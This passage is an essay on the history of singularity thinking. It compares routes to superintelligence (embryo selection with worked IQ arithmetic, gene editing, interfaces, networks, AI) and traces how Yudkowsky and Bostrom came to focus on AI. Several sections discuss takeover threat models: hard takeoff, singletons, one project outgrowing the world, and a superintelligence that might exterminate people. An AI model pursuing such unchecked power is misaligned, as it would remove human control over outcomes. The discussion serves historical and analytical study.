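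A link that carried much more would have to become part of how the brain works. Vinge thought it would be difficult to take over an existing path such as the optic nerve, but he called adding a high-bandwidth channel to the paths already present "vastly more intractable". He wrote that simply putting a grid of receivers into a fully formed brain "certainly won't do it", so he proposed his experiments on animal embryos, whose brains are still forming. He expected no amplification from them in the first years, but thought they might eventually produce animals with additional senses and interesting intellectual abilities.

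## Improving the human brain by biology

The biological route uses drugs, surgery or genetic changes to make the brain itself more intelligent, without attaching a computer. Vinge gave this route only one line in his 1993 list, but he took his example of a transformation within hours from a story about biology, Greg Bear's "Blood Music" (1983), in which a researcher makes cells from his own blood intelligent and they spread.

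By 2010 Vinge had dropped biology from his list of paths to the singularity, without giving a reason. The list then consisted of AI, intelligence amplification, computer networks plus humanity, and Digital Gaia. In the talk where he presented this list, he said of linked minds that biological life "doesn't have legs", a remark that applies more strongly to a fully organic mind.

### Algernon's Law

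*Algernon's Law* (Yudkowsky, 1996) makes the best-known argument against easy gains: "Any simple major enhancement to human intelligence is a net evolutionary disadvantage." The rule is named after the laboratory mouse in Daniel Keyes's story "Flowers for Algernon", in which an operation makes the mouse, and then a man, brilliant for a while before both decline.

Mutations happen all the time, so if one simple mutation could make people much cleverer, it has probably already occurred. If it had also helped its carriers leave more descendants, it would have spread until everyone had it. Since nobody has it, it presumably had a drawback. The same argument applies to a drug that makes people much cleverer, because a mutation could often make the body produce more of a similar substance.

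The programmer Hal Finney (2002) objected that evolution has not had long to work on human intelligence. He counted about a million years, or 50,000 generations, which bacteria that divide every hour get through in six years. A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that the breeding population was 10,000, that each person carried two copies of the genome, and that a given letter of DNA mutated once in 100 million copies. Over 50,000 generations, that letter would have mutated about

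20,000 × 50,000 × 10⁻⁸ = 10 times

Most new mutations disappear by chance, even useful ones. If this mutation gave its carriers 1 per cent more surviving children, each of its ten occurrences would have about a 2 per cent chance of spreading, and the chance that at least one spread would be only 18 per cent. With a 10 per cent advantage, that overall chance would be about 86 per cent. Evolution has therefore probably found most simple changes with large benefits and missed most of those with small ones.

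Yudkowsky also qualified his wording of Algernon's Law over time. In *Sites: Staring Into The Singularity & Algernon's Law* (1996), the post that announced the law, he applied it to any simple enhancement. His 1999 revision has the word "major", and in *Re: improvement via evolution* (2002) he added "probably".

He did not mean the law to rule out enhancement. He compared it to Murphy's law, which engineers learn so that they can design around it. He proposed getting around his own law by having surgeons stimulate a child's emotional centres, so that the growing brain would give more neurons to one ability and fewer to others. This would produce someone with an unprecedented talent and several weaknesses, and he thought humanity would gain from such people. The plan depended on his guess, for which he had little evidence, that particular emotions activate particular abilities. He called such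 work intelligence amplification, in the broader sense of the term.

### Where evolution leaves room

In *The Wisdom of Nature* (2008), the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the neuroscientist Anders Sandberg turned the same reasoning into a test. They ask of any proposed enhancement why people have not already evolved to have it, and they accept three kinds of answer.

Conditions have changed since the human brain evolved. The brain makes up 2 per cent of the body's mass but uses about 20 per cent of its energy, or about 60 per cent in newborns. When food was scarce, a brain that used more energy could be fatal, and a baby with a larger head might not survive birth. Most people in rich countries now have plenty to eat, and surgeons can deliver babies by caesarean section. Bostrom and Sandberg cite a correlation of about 0.33 between brain size and cognitive ability. If larger brains cause the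 difference in ability, a brain one standard deviation above average in size would add about 0.33 × 15 ≈ 5 IQ points, which is useful but far from superhuman.

Another answer is that people want things that natural selection does not favour. Someone may value mathematical talent even if it doesn't help them have more children. The remaining answer is that evolution could not have produced the change. It cannot make silicon chips, and it can get stuck when every small change to a design makes it worse. The appendix may be an example, because a smaller one is more prone to infection, although having none might be better.

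Yudkowsky had already touched on most of this. He wrote that what benefits our genes does not necessarily benefit us, and that engineers could combine changes that would each be harmful alone. Bostrom and Sandberg's main addition is to require a specific account of the disadvantage an enhancement would have had for our ancestors. If nobody can give one, the enhancement probably has a disadvantage that nobody has noticed, which could be a serious side effect. Passing this test removes only that one reason for suspicion. Stimulants such as modafinil do not pass easily, because sleep does more than save energy.

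Ordinary genetic differences between people offer another way around the law. Thousands of DNA variants affect intelligence, nearly all of them very slightly. Selection is weak on effects that small, so better and worse versions both persist. Parents who want a cleverer child could therefore choose among the combinations they already produce, without needing a new mutation.

### The arithmetic of embryo selection

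In in vitro fertilisation (IVF), a clinic fertilises several eggs outside the body, typically ending up with about five usable embryos. A laboratory can read each embryo's DNA and calculate a polygenic score, which counts the variants associated with a trait and weights each by its estimated effect. The parents can then have the clinic implant the embryo with the highest score. The expected gain over a randomly chosen embryo is roughly

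gain ≈ E(n) × s × r

where E(n) is the expected maximum of n random draws from a standard bell curve, s is the spread among sibling embryos in IQ points, and r is the accuracy of the predictor. For ten embryos, E(n) is 1.54. Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo selection for cognitive enhancement*, used a spread of 7.5 points, so a perfect predictor would give 1.54 × 7.5 ≈ 11.5 points. With an accuracy of 0.3, the gain is about 3.5.

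In *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019) simulated selecting embryos for IQ using the genomes of 919 young Greek men. They paired the genomes at random as couples, gave each couple ten simulated embryos, and scored the embryos with the best published predictor, which explained 4.3 per cent of the variance in IQ (a correlation of 0.21). The best of ten embryos had a predicted IQ about 3 points above the average, and the best of five about 2.5 points above.

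The two calculations agree better than their inputs suggest because they define accuracy differently. The spread of 7.5 covers only the genetic part of IQ, assuming that genes account for half of the variance in the population, so the matching accuracy is the correlation between the score and that genetic part. Karavani and colleagues use the correlation with IQ itself. Siblings' scores have half the variance of scores in the population, so the matching spread is 15/√2 ≈ 10.6, and the gain is 1.54 × 10.6 × 0.21 ≈ 3.4 points. Dividing 0.21 by √0.5 converts it to the other definition and gives 0.3, the figure used above. If a score's correlation with IQ itself is 0.3, using a spread of 7.5 gives a gain of 3.5 points instead of the correct 4.9.

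The last column of the table uses the accuracy that one company claims for its 2026 predictor.

| Embryos | E(n) | Gain with perfect genetic prediction | Gain if the score explains 4.3% of IQ variance | Gain if it explains 19% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 4.2 | 1.2 | 2.6 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 8.7 | 2.6 | 5.4 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 11.5 | 3.4 | 7.1 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 18.8 | 5.5 | 11.6 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 24.3 | 7.1 | 15.0 |

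Better prediction helps more than extra embryos do. Going from ten embryos to a thousand only about doubles the gain, and no clinic could get a thousand embryos from one couple with current methods.

These are averages, and any one child may turn out differently. Karavani and colleagues consider a favourable case where the score explains 15 per cent of the variance and, together with the parents' own IQs, captures everything heritable. The selected child of average parents would have an expected IQ of about 106, but the 95 per cent range would run from 88 to 125, with about a one in four chance of being below average. In real families with many grown-up children, the child with the highest score for height was usually not the tallest.

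### What is on sale, and what geneticists dispute

Parents can already buy this kind of selection. The American company Nucleus Genomics launched its embryo service in June 2025 and introduced new predictive models in September 2026. Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* reports that the company expects a difference of 14.3 IQ points between the highest- and lowest-scoring of ten embryos. The more useful figure is the advantage over an average embryo, about 7.2 points. Both figures follow from the formula if the predictor explains 19 per cent of the variance, as Nucleus says it does. The dispute is about that percentage and how far it applies to a particular couple's embryos.

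A polygenic score may predict IQ across a population partly because it picks up differences between families, such as wealth or parenting. Embryos from one couple will share that background, so only the part of the score that distinguishes siblings helps in choosing between them. King's College London's *What do polygenic scores really predict* describes a study that followed twins from age seven to 26 to separate differences between families from differences between siblings. The summary of *Polygenic Score Prediction Within and Between Sibling Pairs* attributes about half of the predictive power to differences between families. If a score's correlation with IQ is half as strong among siblings, the expected gain from choosing an embryo is also halved.

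The companies report much smaller losses. According to Aporia's *A new polygenic score for intelligence*, the score made by Nucleus's competitor Herasight correlates with test results at about 0.40 in the population and 0.36 among siblings. That would give 1.54 × 10.6 × 0.36 ≈ 5.9 points from ten embryos. Herasight has kept its scoring weights secret, so other researchers cannot fully check the result. However, the geneticist Sasha Gusev, a prominent critic, gives a similar figure in *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*. He estimates about 6 points from ten embryos, but as an upper limit for the best predictor that this kind of study could produce. The size of the gain is therefore less disputed than the title of another of his essays, *Genomic prediction of IQ is modern snake oil*, might suggest. Even if the average gain is 6 points, the forecast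 for any individual child can be very poor.

Nobody has measured the gain in children. The first babies selected as embryos through the Nucleus service are less than a year old, and the company tested its models on about 40,000 adult siblings of European ancestry. *Polygenic risk scores and embryonic screening* points out that such scores work best in populations like the one that supplied the data. Parents of other ancestries can therefore expect a smaller gain.

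Radar Digital also reports that an American advertising watchdog, the National Advertising Division, recommended in September 2026 that Nucleus change or drop some of its claims. The watchdog found that Nucleus had not shown it could accurately identify which embryo would have the highest adult IQ. Nucleus said it would appeal. In December 2025, the American Society for Reproductive Medicine had advised clinics not to offer polygenic screening yet, and said that selecting for traits such as intelligence falls outside reproductive medicine.

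Neither body's advice is law, and American companies sell the service openly. According to the encyclopedia article *Nucleus Genomics*, the company has had to limit some services in Britain and India, where selecting embryos for certain characteristics is illegal.

### Editing genes for intelligence

Selection can only use the variants the parents pass on, whereas editing could in principle put the better version of every variant into one embryo. If 10,000 variants of equal effect account for half of the variance in IQ, and the two versions of each are equally common, then each improved copy adds 0.15 points, and 15 points would take 100 successful edits. An average person would have about 10,000 copies that could be improved, worth 1,500 points if the effects kept adding up. They surely would not, and an IQ of 1,600 has no clear meaning, but the calculation suggests that human genetic variation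 is unlikely to be the first limit on editing.

Knowledge of which variants to edit is much scarcer. Neighbouring pieces of DNA usually pass to a child together, so a variant in a polygenic score may only be a marker for a nearby one that causes the effect. A marker is good enough for choosing an embryo, but editing it would do nothing. Many variants also affect several traits. Bostrom and Sandberg mention a version of the APOE gene that raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease but protects against childhood diarrhoea and may help early cognitive development. Each additional edit also adds to the risk of accidentally damaging the genome.

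Researchers are nowhere near making a hundred edits to an embryo. In 2018 the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced the first babies born from edited embryos, which he had tried to make resistant to HIV. A Chinese court later sent him to prison. British law forbids implanting an embryo with edited nuclear DNA. In 2015 the US Congress barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering trials of such embryos, and it renewed the ban in later years.

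Investors are still interested. 凤凰网's *胚胎基因编辑商业化未止步* (2026), a Chinese summary of a *Financial Times* report, describes a small industry with high turnover. Bootstrap Bio ran out of money, and Manhattan Genomics broke up after a dispute between its founders. Neither had announced a scientific breakthrough. Another company, Preventive, has raised nearly $30 million from investors including Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. These companies say they aim to prevent inherited disease, though some of their supporters also hope to influence intelligence. Stein (2026) reports in *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* that one of Manhattan's founders, Cathy Tie, has since started Origin Genomics, which wants to correct disease-causing genes and is still testing its method on cells.

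### Twenty years to grow up

Even a perfect method of selecting or editing embryos would be slow, because a child needs about twenty years, and usually longer, before doing any research. Someone selected or edited as an embryo in 2026 could start in about 2046. To contribute by 2030, the end of Vinge's range, a person would have to have been born by 2010, before anyone had a useful polygenic score for intelligence. Only an enhancement that works in adults could still meet his date.

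The delay also prevents a runaway. Cleverer parents may invent better methods of selection, but their children do not grow up any faster, so the steps cannot keep getting shorter. At 7 points a generation, a gain of 35 points would take five generations, or at least a century. A contributor to a 1998 mailing-list debate, *Re: Singularity: Human AI to superhuman*, made the related point that people who control genetics improve someone else, who may later improve others, whereas a self-improving program works directly on itself.

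The social effects could still be large. If every couple's children gained 7 IQ points, more than four times as many people would have an IQ above 145. Those people could speed up research of every kind, including research on AI, and some writers have proposed them as an answer to AI's dangers. But people this intelligent already exist, and selection would only make them more common. Shulman and Bostrom expected selection alone to have a significant but probably not drastic impact over fifty years.

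They were more interested in a way to skip most of the generations. In iterated embryo selection, which Shulman first described in 2009, a laboratory takes stem cells from the highest-scoring embryos and turns them into eggs and sperm. It combines these to make new embryos, selects the best and repeats the process, without anyone being born in between. EA Forum's *Iterated embryo selection* puts the possible gain at several standard deviations, which could take a person beyond the existing human range. The main obstacle is that nobody can yet reliably make human eggs and sperm from stem cells.

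Ten rounds at 7 points each would in theory add 70 points. The real gain would probably be lower, because each round uses up some of the genetic variation and makes the embryos' genomes less like those of the people the score was based on. If each round took six months, the laboratory work would take five years, and the child would need another twenty to grow up.

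## How AI risk writing came to treat one route, 1996 to 2014

In 1996, when Eliezer Yudkowsky announced Algernon's Law, he was still proposing brain surgery on children as a way to raise intelligence. Two years later he expected the singularity to come from AI, partly because the surgery would take too long, since the children would have to grow up. This was one of the earliest reasons that someone who later wrote about AI risk gave for passing over the other routes. In 2014, Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, the best-known book on the dangers of AI, reviewed five paths in one chapter and devoted most of the rest of the book to machines.

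### Thirteen comments on the singularity

In 1998 Robin Hanson collected comments on Vinge's singularity from thirteen people, himself included, and Vinge replied to each. Most contributors focused on how sudden the event would be and whether anyone could say anything about the world after it. The routes were a side issue, and only one contributor listed all four.

That was Max More, a philosopher and leading transhumanist, someone who favours using technology to overcome human limits. More noted that the awakening of a computer was "only one of several possible initiators" and named networks, interfaces and biotechnology as the others. He thought superintelligence would most likely come from better integration of people and machines. It could then spread quickly, but it would speed up the existing economy rather than overturn it within days. A lone brilliant machine would still need money,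 experiments and the cooperation of slower organisations. He expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". Yet even More, who favoured another route, treated AI as the main case to answer, and the first assumption he set out to attack was that human-level AI would quickly lead to superintelligence.

Bostrom discussed only machines and gave no reason for leaving out computer networks, human-computer interfaces and biology. He wrote that, given powerful enough hardware, people could develop an intelligence from scratch with methods such as neural networks, or they could upload outstanding human brains by scanning them and running the copies on a computer at higher speed. He guessed that the first method would work fairly soon, perhaps within a few years, but that uploads might come first if the software turned out to be very hard.

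Bostrom's comment also contains most of the single-agent picture. In a parenthesis about several independent, competing agents, he added "which I suspect there might not be", but he gave no argument for this suspicion. He thought a superintelligence would keep its most fundamental values however clever it became, arguing that a tendency to revolt against one's makers is at most a fact about human psychology, which a machine need not share. He imagined a superintelligence whose sole purpose was to turn the matter of the universe into as many park benches as possible. If such a mind held power, its values would determine what the world became.

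Other contributors took AI seriously but did not expect a single agent. Anders Sandberg doubted that superintelligent AI would give its first owner power over everyone else, because it would follow years of shared research, rival groups and early prototypes. The transhumanist writer Alexander Chislenko came closest to Vinge's idea of merging minds. He expected small specialised units to combine temporarily for each purpose, until the idea of a fixed identity became obsolete. He hoped for a "free-market Society of Mind" rather than a "lop-sided and fragile super-Borg".

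The physicist Michael Nielsen began with Vinge's summary of the singularity in *Wired*, which mentions only machines. Nielsen assumed that people would build machines more intelligent than themselves, but called it "highly questionable" that the machines would dominate every area in which humans care about being on top. He observed that the physicist Richard Feynman never ran for president, and that both humans and bacteria have a good claim to be the dominant species on Earth. Vinge found the bacteria example especially interesting, but warned that even if the greatest minds preferred to live elsewhere, "second and third rate superhumans" might stay behind. Nielsen's starting point suggests that Vinge's own short summaries helped to narrow the subject to machines.

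Yudkowsky gave enhanced humans a role only in the first stage of his account, which begins with the first "transhuman", or with a specialist who is beyond human in at least one area. Technology and minds then improve each other, perhaps for a generation. Eventually somebody writes a seed AI, a program that may start far below human level but can improve its own design. From there the process might take a fraction of a second. Enhanced people matter mainly because they can write the program.

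Yudkowsky also thought the slow stage was dangerous, since it would bring new weapons before wiser minds. "A quick-kill Singularity via AI avoids these dangers", he wrote. Vinge replied that he felt "great emotional resonance" with Yudkowsky's comments, and that this was a reason to judge them carefully. His remark about ideologies that present themselves as both good and inevitable was addressed to Yudkowsky.

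### The two-stage cycle

Yudkowsky defended this ranking in a mailing-list post of 12 September 1998. Hal Finney had pointed out that in Vinge's novel *Marooned in Realtime* the singularity seems to come from technology that joins people into a group mind, without advanced AI. Yudkowsky agreed that Vinge's earlier fiction was about enhanced humans. But he called enhancement slow, because technology has to improve a mind before the improved mind can improve the technology, "a two-stage cycle", while an AI that improves itself has a one-step cycle. He wrote that the slow version was great for stories, but that in real life he expected the singularity to come from AI. He had written guides to neurosurgical enhancement and knew that the methods needed years of lead time and worked best if they began in infancy.

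A simple calculation shows when this reasoning holds. Suppose the first improvement takes a year of thinking, and each improved mind needs half as long as the last to design the next improvement. If nothing else takes time, all the improvements together take

1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 2 years

and the result is a runaway. If each round also includes a fixed delay of d years, n rounds take about

nd + 2 years

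Ten rounds take about 202 years if each includes a 20-year delay for a child to grow up, and 12 years if the delay is one year, for an adult to have an operation and get used to it.

The argument is therefore strong against changes that have to begin in infancy. It is weaker against interfaces, because an engineer could upgrade the computer without touching the brain, and weaker still against networks, whose members can install new software overnight. AI also has a delay, because AI companies in 2026 usually obtain a more capable system by training a new model, which takes months, on chips that take years to develop. Yudkowsky had pictured a program that rewrites its own code, for which d would be close to zero.

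### A race against nanotechnology

On 1 January 2000, Yudkowsky published a full strategy, *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000). It proposed developing a seed AI by 2010, and preferably by 2005, and called AI the "best candidate for creating the Singularity". He thought the technology most likely to wipe out the human race was nanotechnology, meaning machines that build things atom by atom, including copies of themselves. He expected governments to turn it into weapons and wanted the AI finished before they did.

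The plan includes his estimates of when each technology would arrive if progress continued at its current rate and none of the others came first.

| Technology | Yudkowsky's estimate in 2000 |
|---|---|
| Nanotechnology | 2010, perhaps earlier |
| Adults with brains altered for greater rationality | 2015 |
| AI | 2020 |
| "Vingean headbands", which link a mind to a computer | 2020 |
| People enhanced as children and old enough to contribute | 2030 |
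| Uploading | 2040 |

On these figures, AI had no lead over the interface route, since the headbands have the same date. Its advantage was that Yudkowsky considered it "easy" to invest in and relatively easy to accelerate, while he thought it was basically impossible to get uploads before nanotechnology. The altered adults come earlier in the table, but he wanted them for their honesty and good judgement and did not expect them to be superhuman.

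Yudkowsky compared strategies by their expected value, the same quantity that the agent in the single-agent picture maximises. In his example, one action gives a 30 per cent chance of a war fought with nanotechnology and a 50 per cent chance of a singularity, while another lowers these to 20 and 45 per cent. If the singularity is worth 1, the war −1 and anything else 0, the first action scores 0.20 and the second 0.25, so the second is better although it makes the singularity less likely. Yudkowsky said that he never did the arithmetic and used only rules of thumb derived from it. One was to avoid quarrels between supporters of different routes, because quarrels would make every kind of singularity less likely and the war more likely. He wrote that nobody could "afford to be picky" about which kind came. He also doubted that it would matter whether a mature mind had started out as "a baby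 human or a baby AI".

Human amplification remained in the plan as a last resort. If nanotechnology came first, people could try attaching tiny devices to individual neurons, hoping to produce someone able to write a seed AI or otherwise rescue humanity. Yudkowsky had little confidence in this, because devices that work safely inside a brain are harder to make than weapons that work in the open air. The plan was 403 kilobytes long, according to *SITE*, the message that announced it (Yudkowsky, 2000). An appendix entitled "IA and AI" took up 4 kilobytes of the plan.

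Over successive versions of the plan, he also moved towards a smaller and more concentrated project. An earlier draft would have run the final program on computers across the internet. He dropped this because it would attract protest and regulation and because too much could go wrong. The published version still relied on volunteers and a new industry to develop the AI. A note added after the founding of the Singularity Institute, the research organisation he had called for, replaced the industry with a private research team. This change was more about who would build the AI than what kind of mind it would be, since a program spread over the internet could also have been a single agent. But it left one team with one program as the standard picture of how a singularity would begin.

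### How the preferred route became the main danger

Yudkowsky first chose AI as the quickest way to something he wanted, and only later came to see it as the main danger. In the 1998 debate, he answered simply "Yes" when the question was whether the singularity was a good thing. In 2000, he treated AI mainly as protection against nanotechnology.

He had considered the possibility that a superintelligence would kill everyone. In 1998 he wrote that he did not know whether singularities improve mortal races or "disassemble us for spare atoms", and that if he had to choose between humanity and the singularity, he would side with the latter. He was calm about this because he believed that moral questions have true answers and that a superintelligence would be better at finding them. If it did exterminate people, he thought, it would have a reason they would agree with if they could understand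 it. He therefore advised programmers against giving an AI fixed goals, since the meaning of any arbitrary goal might change as the machine developed.

Bostrom had taken nearly the opposite view in the same debate. He expected a superintelligence to keep the values its creators gave it, and saw a danger that they might make a serious mistake and give it values they didn't intend. If he was right, a superintelligence would not correct that mistake just because it was intelligent.

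By 2001 Yudkowsky was working on the problem as Bostrom had described it. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, he asked whether a new mind would be "safe or uncaring, helpful or hostile", and set out a design meant to make it benevolent. His view of what a superintelligence would want had changed greatly, but he still expected AI to come first, so the reasons he had given for hurrying towards it became reasons to worry about it. If AI was the fastest route and the easiest to accelerate, somebody careless might build it before anyone knew how to make it safe.

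The Singularity Institute's later summary of the subject left out the other routes. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, begins with I. J. Good's idea of machines that make themselves smarter, and adds that later authors, including Vinge, called this the technological singularity. Vinge had quoted Good, so the simplification was easy to make, but Vinge's definition also covers enhanced people and networks. Even Yudkowsky did not fully adopt the narrower vocabulary. His own introduction to the topic still calls AI "one of the technologies" that could exceed the human level, though that sentence does not name the others.

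### The case against amplification in 2008

The book *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008) brought Yudkowsky's argument to an academic readership. In his chapter, "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", Yudkowsky (2008) considered someone nervous about AI who would rather scan human brains into computers and upgrade them step by step. He doubted this could happen first, because upgrading a scanned brain would take enormous computing power and a detailed understanding of how the brain produces intelligence. Anyone who had both would find it easier to build an AI from scratch.

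He added that the human brain is not made to be altered. Its parts evolved to work together within narrow limits, and even a change in its chemical balance can cause serious mental illness, so an upgraded person might not stay sane. People improve themselves by learning and practising, and new knowledge helps them find more, but their brains are much the same as they were ten thousand years ago. An AI, by contrast, might be able to rewrite every part of itself.

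As he predicted, capable AI has arrived before upgraded brains. His reason fits events less well, since developers built that AI without a detailed understanding of intelligence. A present-day model can help its developers train a successor, but it cannot simply look up how its own mind works and correct the design.

In November of the same year, Yudkowsky and Hanson debated whether one AI project could outgrow the rest of the world. Hanson raised Douglas Engelbart's programme as a test case, suggesting that if tools for making better tools ever let one group pull ahead, Engelbart's laboratory should have been a good candidate. In *Engelbart*, Yudkowsky (2008) explained the laboratory's failure to do so by comparing self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction, where k is the average number of further improvements that each improvement sets off. The process grows if k is above 1 and dies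 out if k is below 1.

For a tool that raises productivity by 50 per cent, he imagined a knock-on gain of 10 per cent and then one of 1 per cent. Together these come to

1.50 × 1.10 × 1.01 ≈ 1.67

or about two-thirds more output, after which the process is over. Most office tools, he thought, do worse than that, because they help with the visible part of a job and leave the thinking alone. Cutting and pasting text is much easier on a computer than on a typewriter. But if the inventor overestimates tenfold how much of a writer's effort goes into fighting the typewriter, an expected gain of 20 per cent turns out to be 2. A laboratory also depends on everyone else's progress. If it produces 1 per cent of the advances it uses, a 50 per cent improvement in its own work speeds it up by only half a per cent. To make an ordinary user as capable as Engelbart, Yudkowsky wrote, one would probably have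 to "reach into the brain and rewire neural circuitry directly".

This explains well why Engelbart's laboratory did not take over the world, but it is a weaker argument against amplification as Vinge meant it. Vinge wanted to know what could produce superhuman intelligence, whereas Hanson and Yudkowsky were discussing what could put one group far ahead of all others. Yudkowsky granted that Engelbart's inventions had led to "a broad slow cascade" that became part of ordinary economic growth. A network that includes most of humanity has no outside world to get ahead of, so the argument about the 1 per cent does not apply to it. By 2008, a route counted as important in this debate only if it offered a fast, local takeover, and of the four only the computer route seemed to.

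Hanson took Yudkowsky's central reason to be that "an AI can change its basic mental architecture, and humans can't". On this view, a program could go from much stupider than people to much smarter in less than a week. Hanson accepted that architecture affects how fast a mind can grow, but he found this speed the hardest part to believe because it was far faster than earlier growth rates and than most of the AI researchers he had talked to expected.

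They also argued over whether one decision-maker would be desirable. Bostrom had introduced the word "singleton" for a world order in which a single agency makes the highest-level decisions. Yudkowsky thought that any satisfactory future needed either a singleton or at least stable rules that held everywhere, to prevent, for example, a sadist from torturing vast numbers of captive minds in a remote star system. A singleton could consist of many minds, and Yudkowsky suggested a community of uploads with a shared constitution and majority votes as an alternative to a runaway AI. His wish for unified control was therefore separate from his forecast that one machine would get ahead of everyone else, although a machine with the right goals would have fulfilled both.

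In the comments, Yudkowsky added that if he thought a hard takeoff by AI was impossible, he would turn to human enhancement, uploading or slower kinds of AI. He has since moved closer to that position for a different reason. According to *HIA and X-risk part 1* (tsvibt, 2025), he now suggests human amplification as a main way to avoid extinction by AI, if people can first delay AI.

### Five paths in *Superintelligence*

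Bostrom's *Superintelligence* opens with a fable about sparrows who decide to find an owl's egg and raise the owl to help them. Only the one-eyed sparrow Scronkfinkle asks how they would tame it. The birds would also consider a crow or a baby weasel, but nobody proposes breeding stronger sparrows. Most of the book is about how to control a powerful being of a different kind, and the fable introduces that problem well.

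In the broader second chapter, Bostrom reviews five paths to superintelligence, which he defines as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all areas of interest. The paths are AI, whole brain emulation (his name for uploading), biological enhancement, brain-computer interfaces, and networks and organisations. They include all four of Vinge's routes and add uploading.

He thought AI was feasible partly because evolution had produced human intelligence without foresight, which suggests that engineers with foresight could do it too. He was unsure how long it would take, and thought that finding a missing insight might bring success rather suddenly. Machines would also have room to grow, since they can be much larger and faster than human brains.

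Brain emulation needs fewer new ideas than AI does. It requires a machine that can scan a brain in fine detail, software that turns the scans into a working model, and a computer powerful enough to run the model. The result would be a digital mind that its owners could copy and speed up. Bostrom did not expect this soon, and he thought people would have more warning of an emulation than of an AI because all three technologies need visible progress.

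He considered biological enhancement clearly feasible and discussed it at some length, using his earlier work with Carl Shulman on embryo selection. He estimated that, with perfect prediction, ten rounds of choosing the best of ten embryos in the laboratory could raise IQ by up to 130 points, which might be enough for a weak form of superintelligence. But the children would need decades to grow up, and he thought machines had far greater ultimate potential. He expected enhanced people to matter mostly because they would do better science, which would bring AI or brain emulation closer.

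He was most dismissive of interfaces. Implants carry a risk of infection and bleeding, and a healthy person can get most of the same benefits from a device outside the body. A faster connection would not help much either, since the eyes already deliver information faster than the brain can make sense of it. Linking two brains directly would be harder still, because each person's neurons represent concepts differently. Measurements that Zheng and Meister published ten years later support his view that the bottleneck is in processing information rather than receiving it.

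He thought networks and organisations could gradually make humanity as a whole more intelligent, as writing, science and the internet already had. He mentioned Vinge's essay in connection with the stronger idea that the internet itself might become a unified mind. He found it hard to believe that this would happen by accident when engineers found it so difficult to do on purpose. He considered it more plausible that many people would improve search tools, data formats and software agents until one last ingredient set off rapid growth in intelligence, but he wrote that this was really a form of the AI path.

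Bostrom's reason for folding this case into AI holds if software agents do the network's thinking, but a network that became superhuman because of the people in it, as Vinge had imagined, would not be AI. Bostrom allowed for that kind of network only as a slow and weak form of superintelligence, and expected it mainly to speed up the development of machines.

He made the comparison between paths more precise with a formula for the rate at which a system's intelligence I grows:

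dI/dt = O/R

Here O is the effort that goes into improving the system, and R is "recalcitrance", the difficulty of making it more intelligent. Suppose R stays constant and the system does most of the work on itself, so that O = cI for some constant c. Then dI/dt = (c/R)I, which is exponential growth. If R also falls as the system becomes more intelligent, the growth is faster than exponential. Bostrom expected R to be high for interfaces and organisations. Genetic enhancement might be fairly easy at first, but the wait for each generation would keep it slow. Only AI and perhaps emulations seemed likely to combine a large O with a low enough R to produce an explosion.

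The formula helps organise the question more than it predicts the outcome, because nobody knows how to measure I or R in advance. The result depends mostly on whether R stays low, which Bostrom had to judge separately for each path. Hanson had made the same point against Vinge in 1998, arguing that the easiest improvements come first, so each further step gets harder.

Bostrom closed his review with an argument Vinge had also used, that having several paths should raise confidence that one of them will succeed. But he added that the paths could lead to the same destination. If enhanced people or better organisations came first, they would still build machine intelligence, which would then outgrow them. This was the most important reason for the book's focus on machine intelligence. The argument does not depend on the other routes failing, because their success would eventually lead to the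 computer route too. But it assumes that enhanced people would choose to build such machines and would be unable to stop others from doing so.

In 1998 Bostrom suspected that there might be only one agent. In Superintelligence (2014), he argued that the number depended on the speed of the takeoff. If it took hours or days, the leading project would probably finish before any rival had begun, and could use its lead to form a singleton. If it took years or decades, several projects would be more likely to go through it at the same time. He gave a whole chapter to worlds with many competing powers, including economies full of copied digital workers, so choosing the computer route did not settle how many agents there would be. Most of the chapters on controlling a superintelligence nevertheless deal with a single system and its goals.

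### Vinge's lists in the same years

While this literature concentrated on AI, Vinge kept revising his own list. He gave one version in his 2005 talk at Accelerating Change and another in *Signs of the singularity* (Vinge, 2008). Gizmodo reproduces the 2008 version, along with his view that any of the five scenarios could happen by 2030. A third version is in the notes for his 2010 talk.

| Path | 1993 | 2005 | 2008 | 2010 |
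|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Listed | Listed | Listed | Listed |
| Internet or networks | With their users | The internet itself | With humanity | With humanity |
| Small networked devices (Digital Gaia) | Mentioned elsewhere in the essay | Listed | Listed | Listed |
| Interfaces | Listed | Under amplification | Listed as amplification | Listed as amplification |
| Biology | Listed | Under amplification | Listed | Absent |

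Digital Gaia brought the number of paths from four to five. In 2005 Vinge had counted biology as a form of intelligence amplification, a broader use of the term than in 1993. He may have meant to do the same in 2010, although his notes on intelligence amplification that year mention only interfaces. In a 2012 interview he again spoke of at least five paths. He expected them to be "all mixed together", and kept them apart mainly because that made them easier to track.

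In a 2010 talk, Vinge still called the variety of paths one of the strongest arguments for the likelihood of the singularity. He estimated that hundreds of thousands of serious researchers were working on these paths, many without knowing they were part of the enterprise. According to his own list of talks, he titled this one "Species of Mind" and used the title again in 2013.

People who looked forward to the singularity and writers who had come to fear it both cited Vinge's essay, but they kept different parts of its list. In the 2010 notes, Vinge wrote that for twenty years the enthusiasts had "concentrated on human-centered possibilities", by which he meant amplification, mind uploads and virtual reality. He considered these interesting but only part of what was coming. The enthusiasts hoped to take part in the singularity, and the best known of them, the inventor Ray Kurzweil, expected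 people to merge with their machines. The writers who feared it were concerned with a machine that would act on its own.

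## Amplified humans as a safer route

Vinge had hoped to show that amplifying people was clearly safer than building a superhuman machine, since it would at least let humans take part in what came next. By the end of his discussion of intelligence amplification in the 1993 essay, he had given up that claim. He was sure only that people should consider such projects and that "they may give us more options", and he found some of them a little scary.

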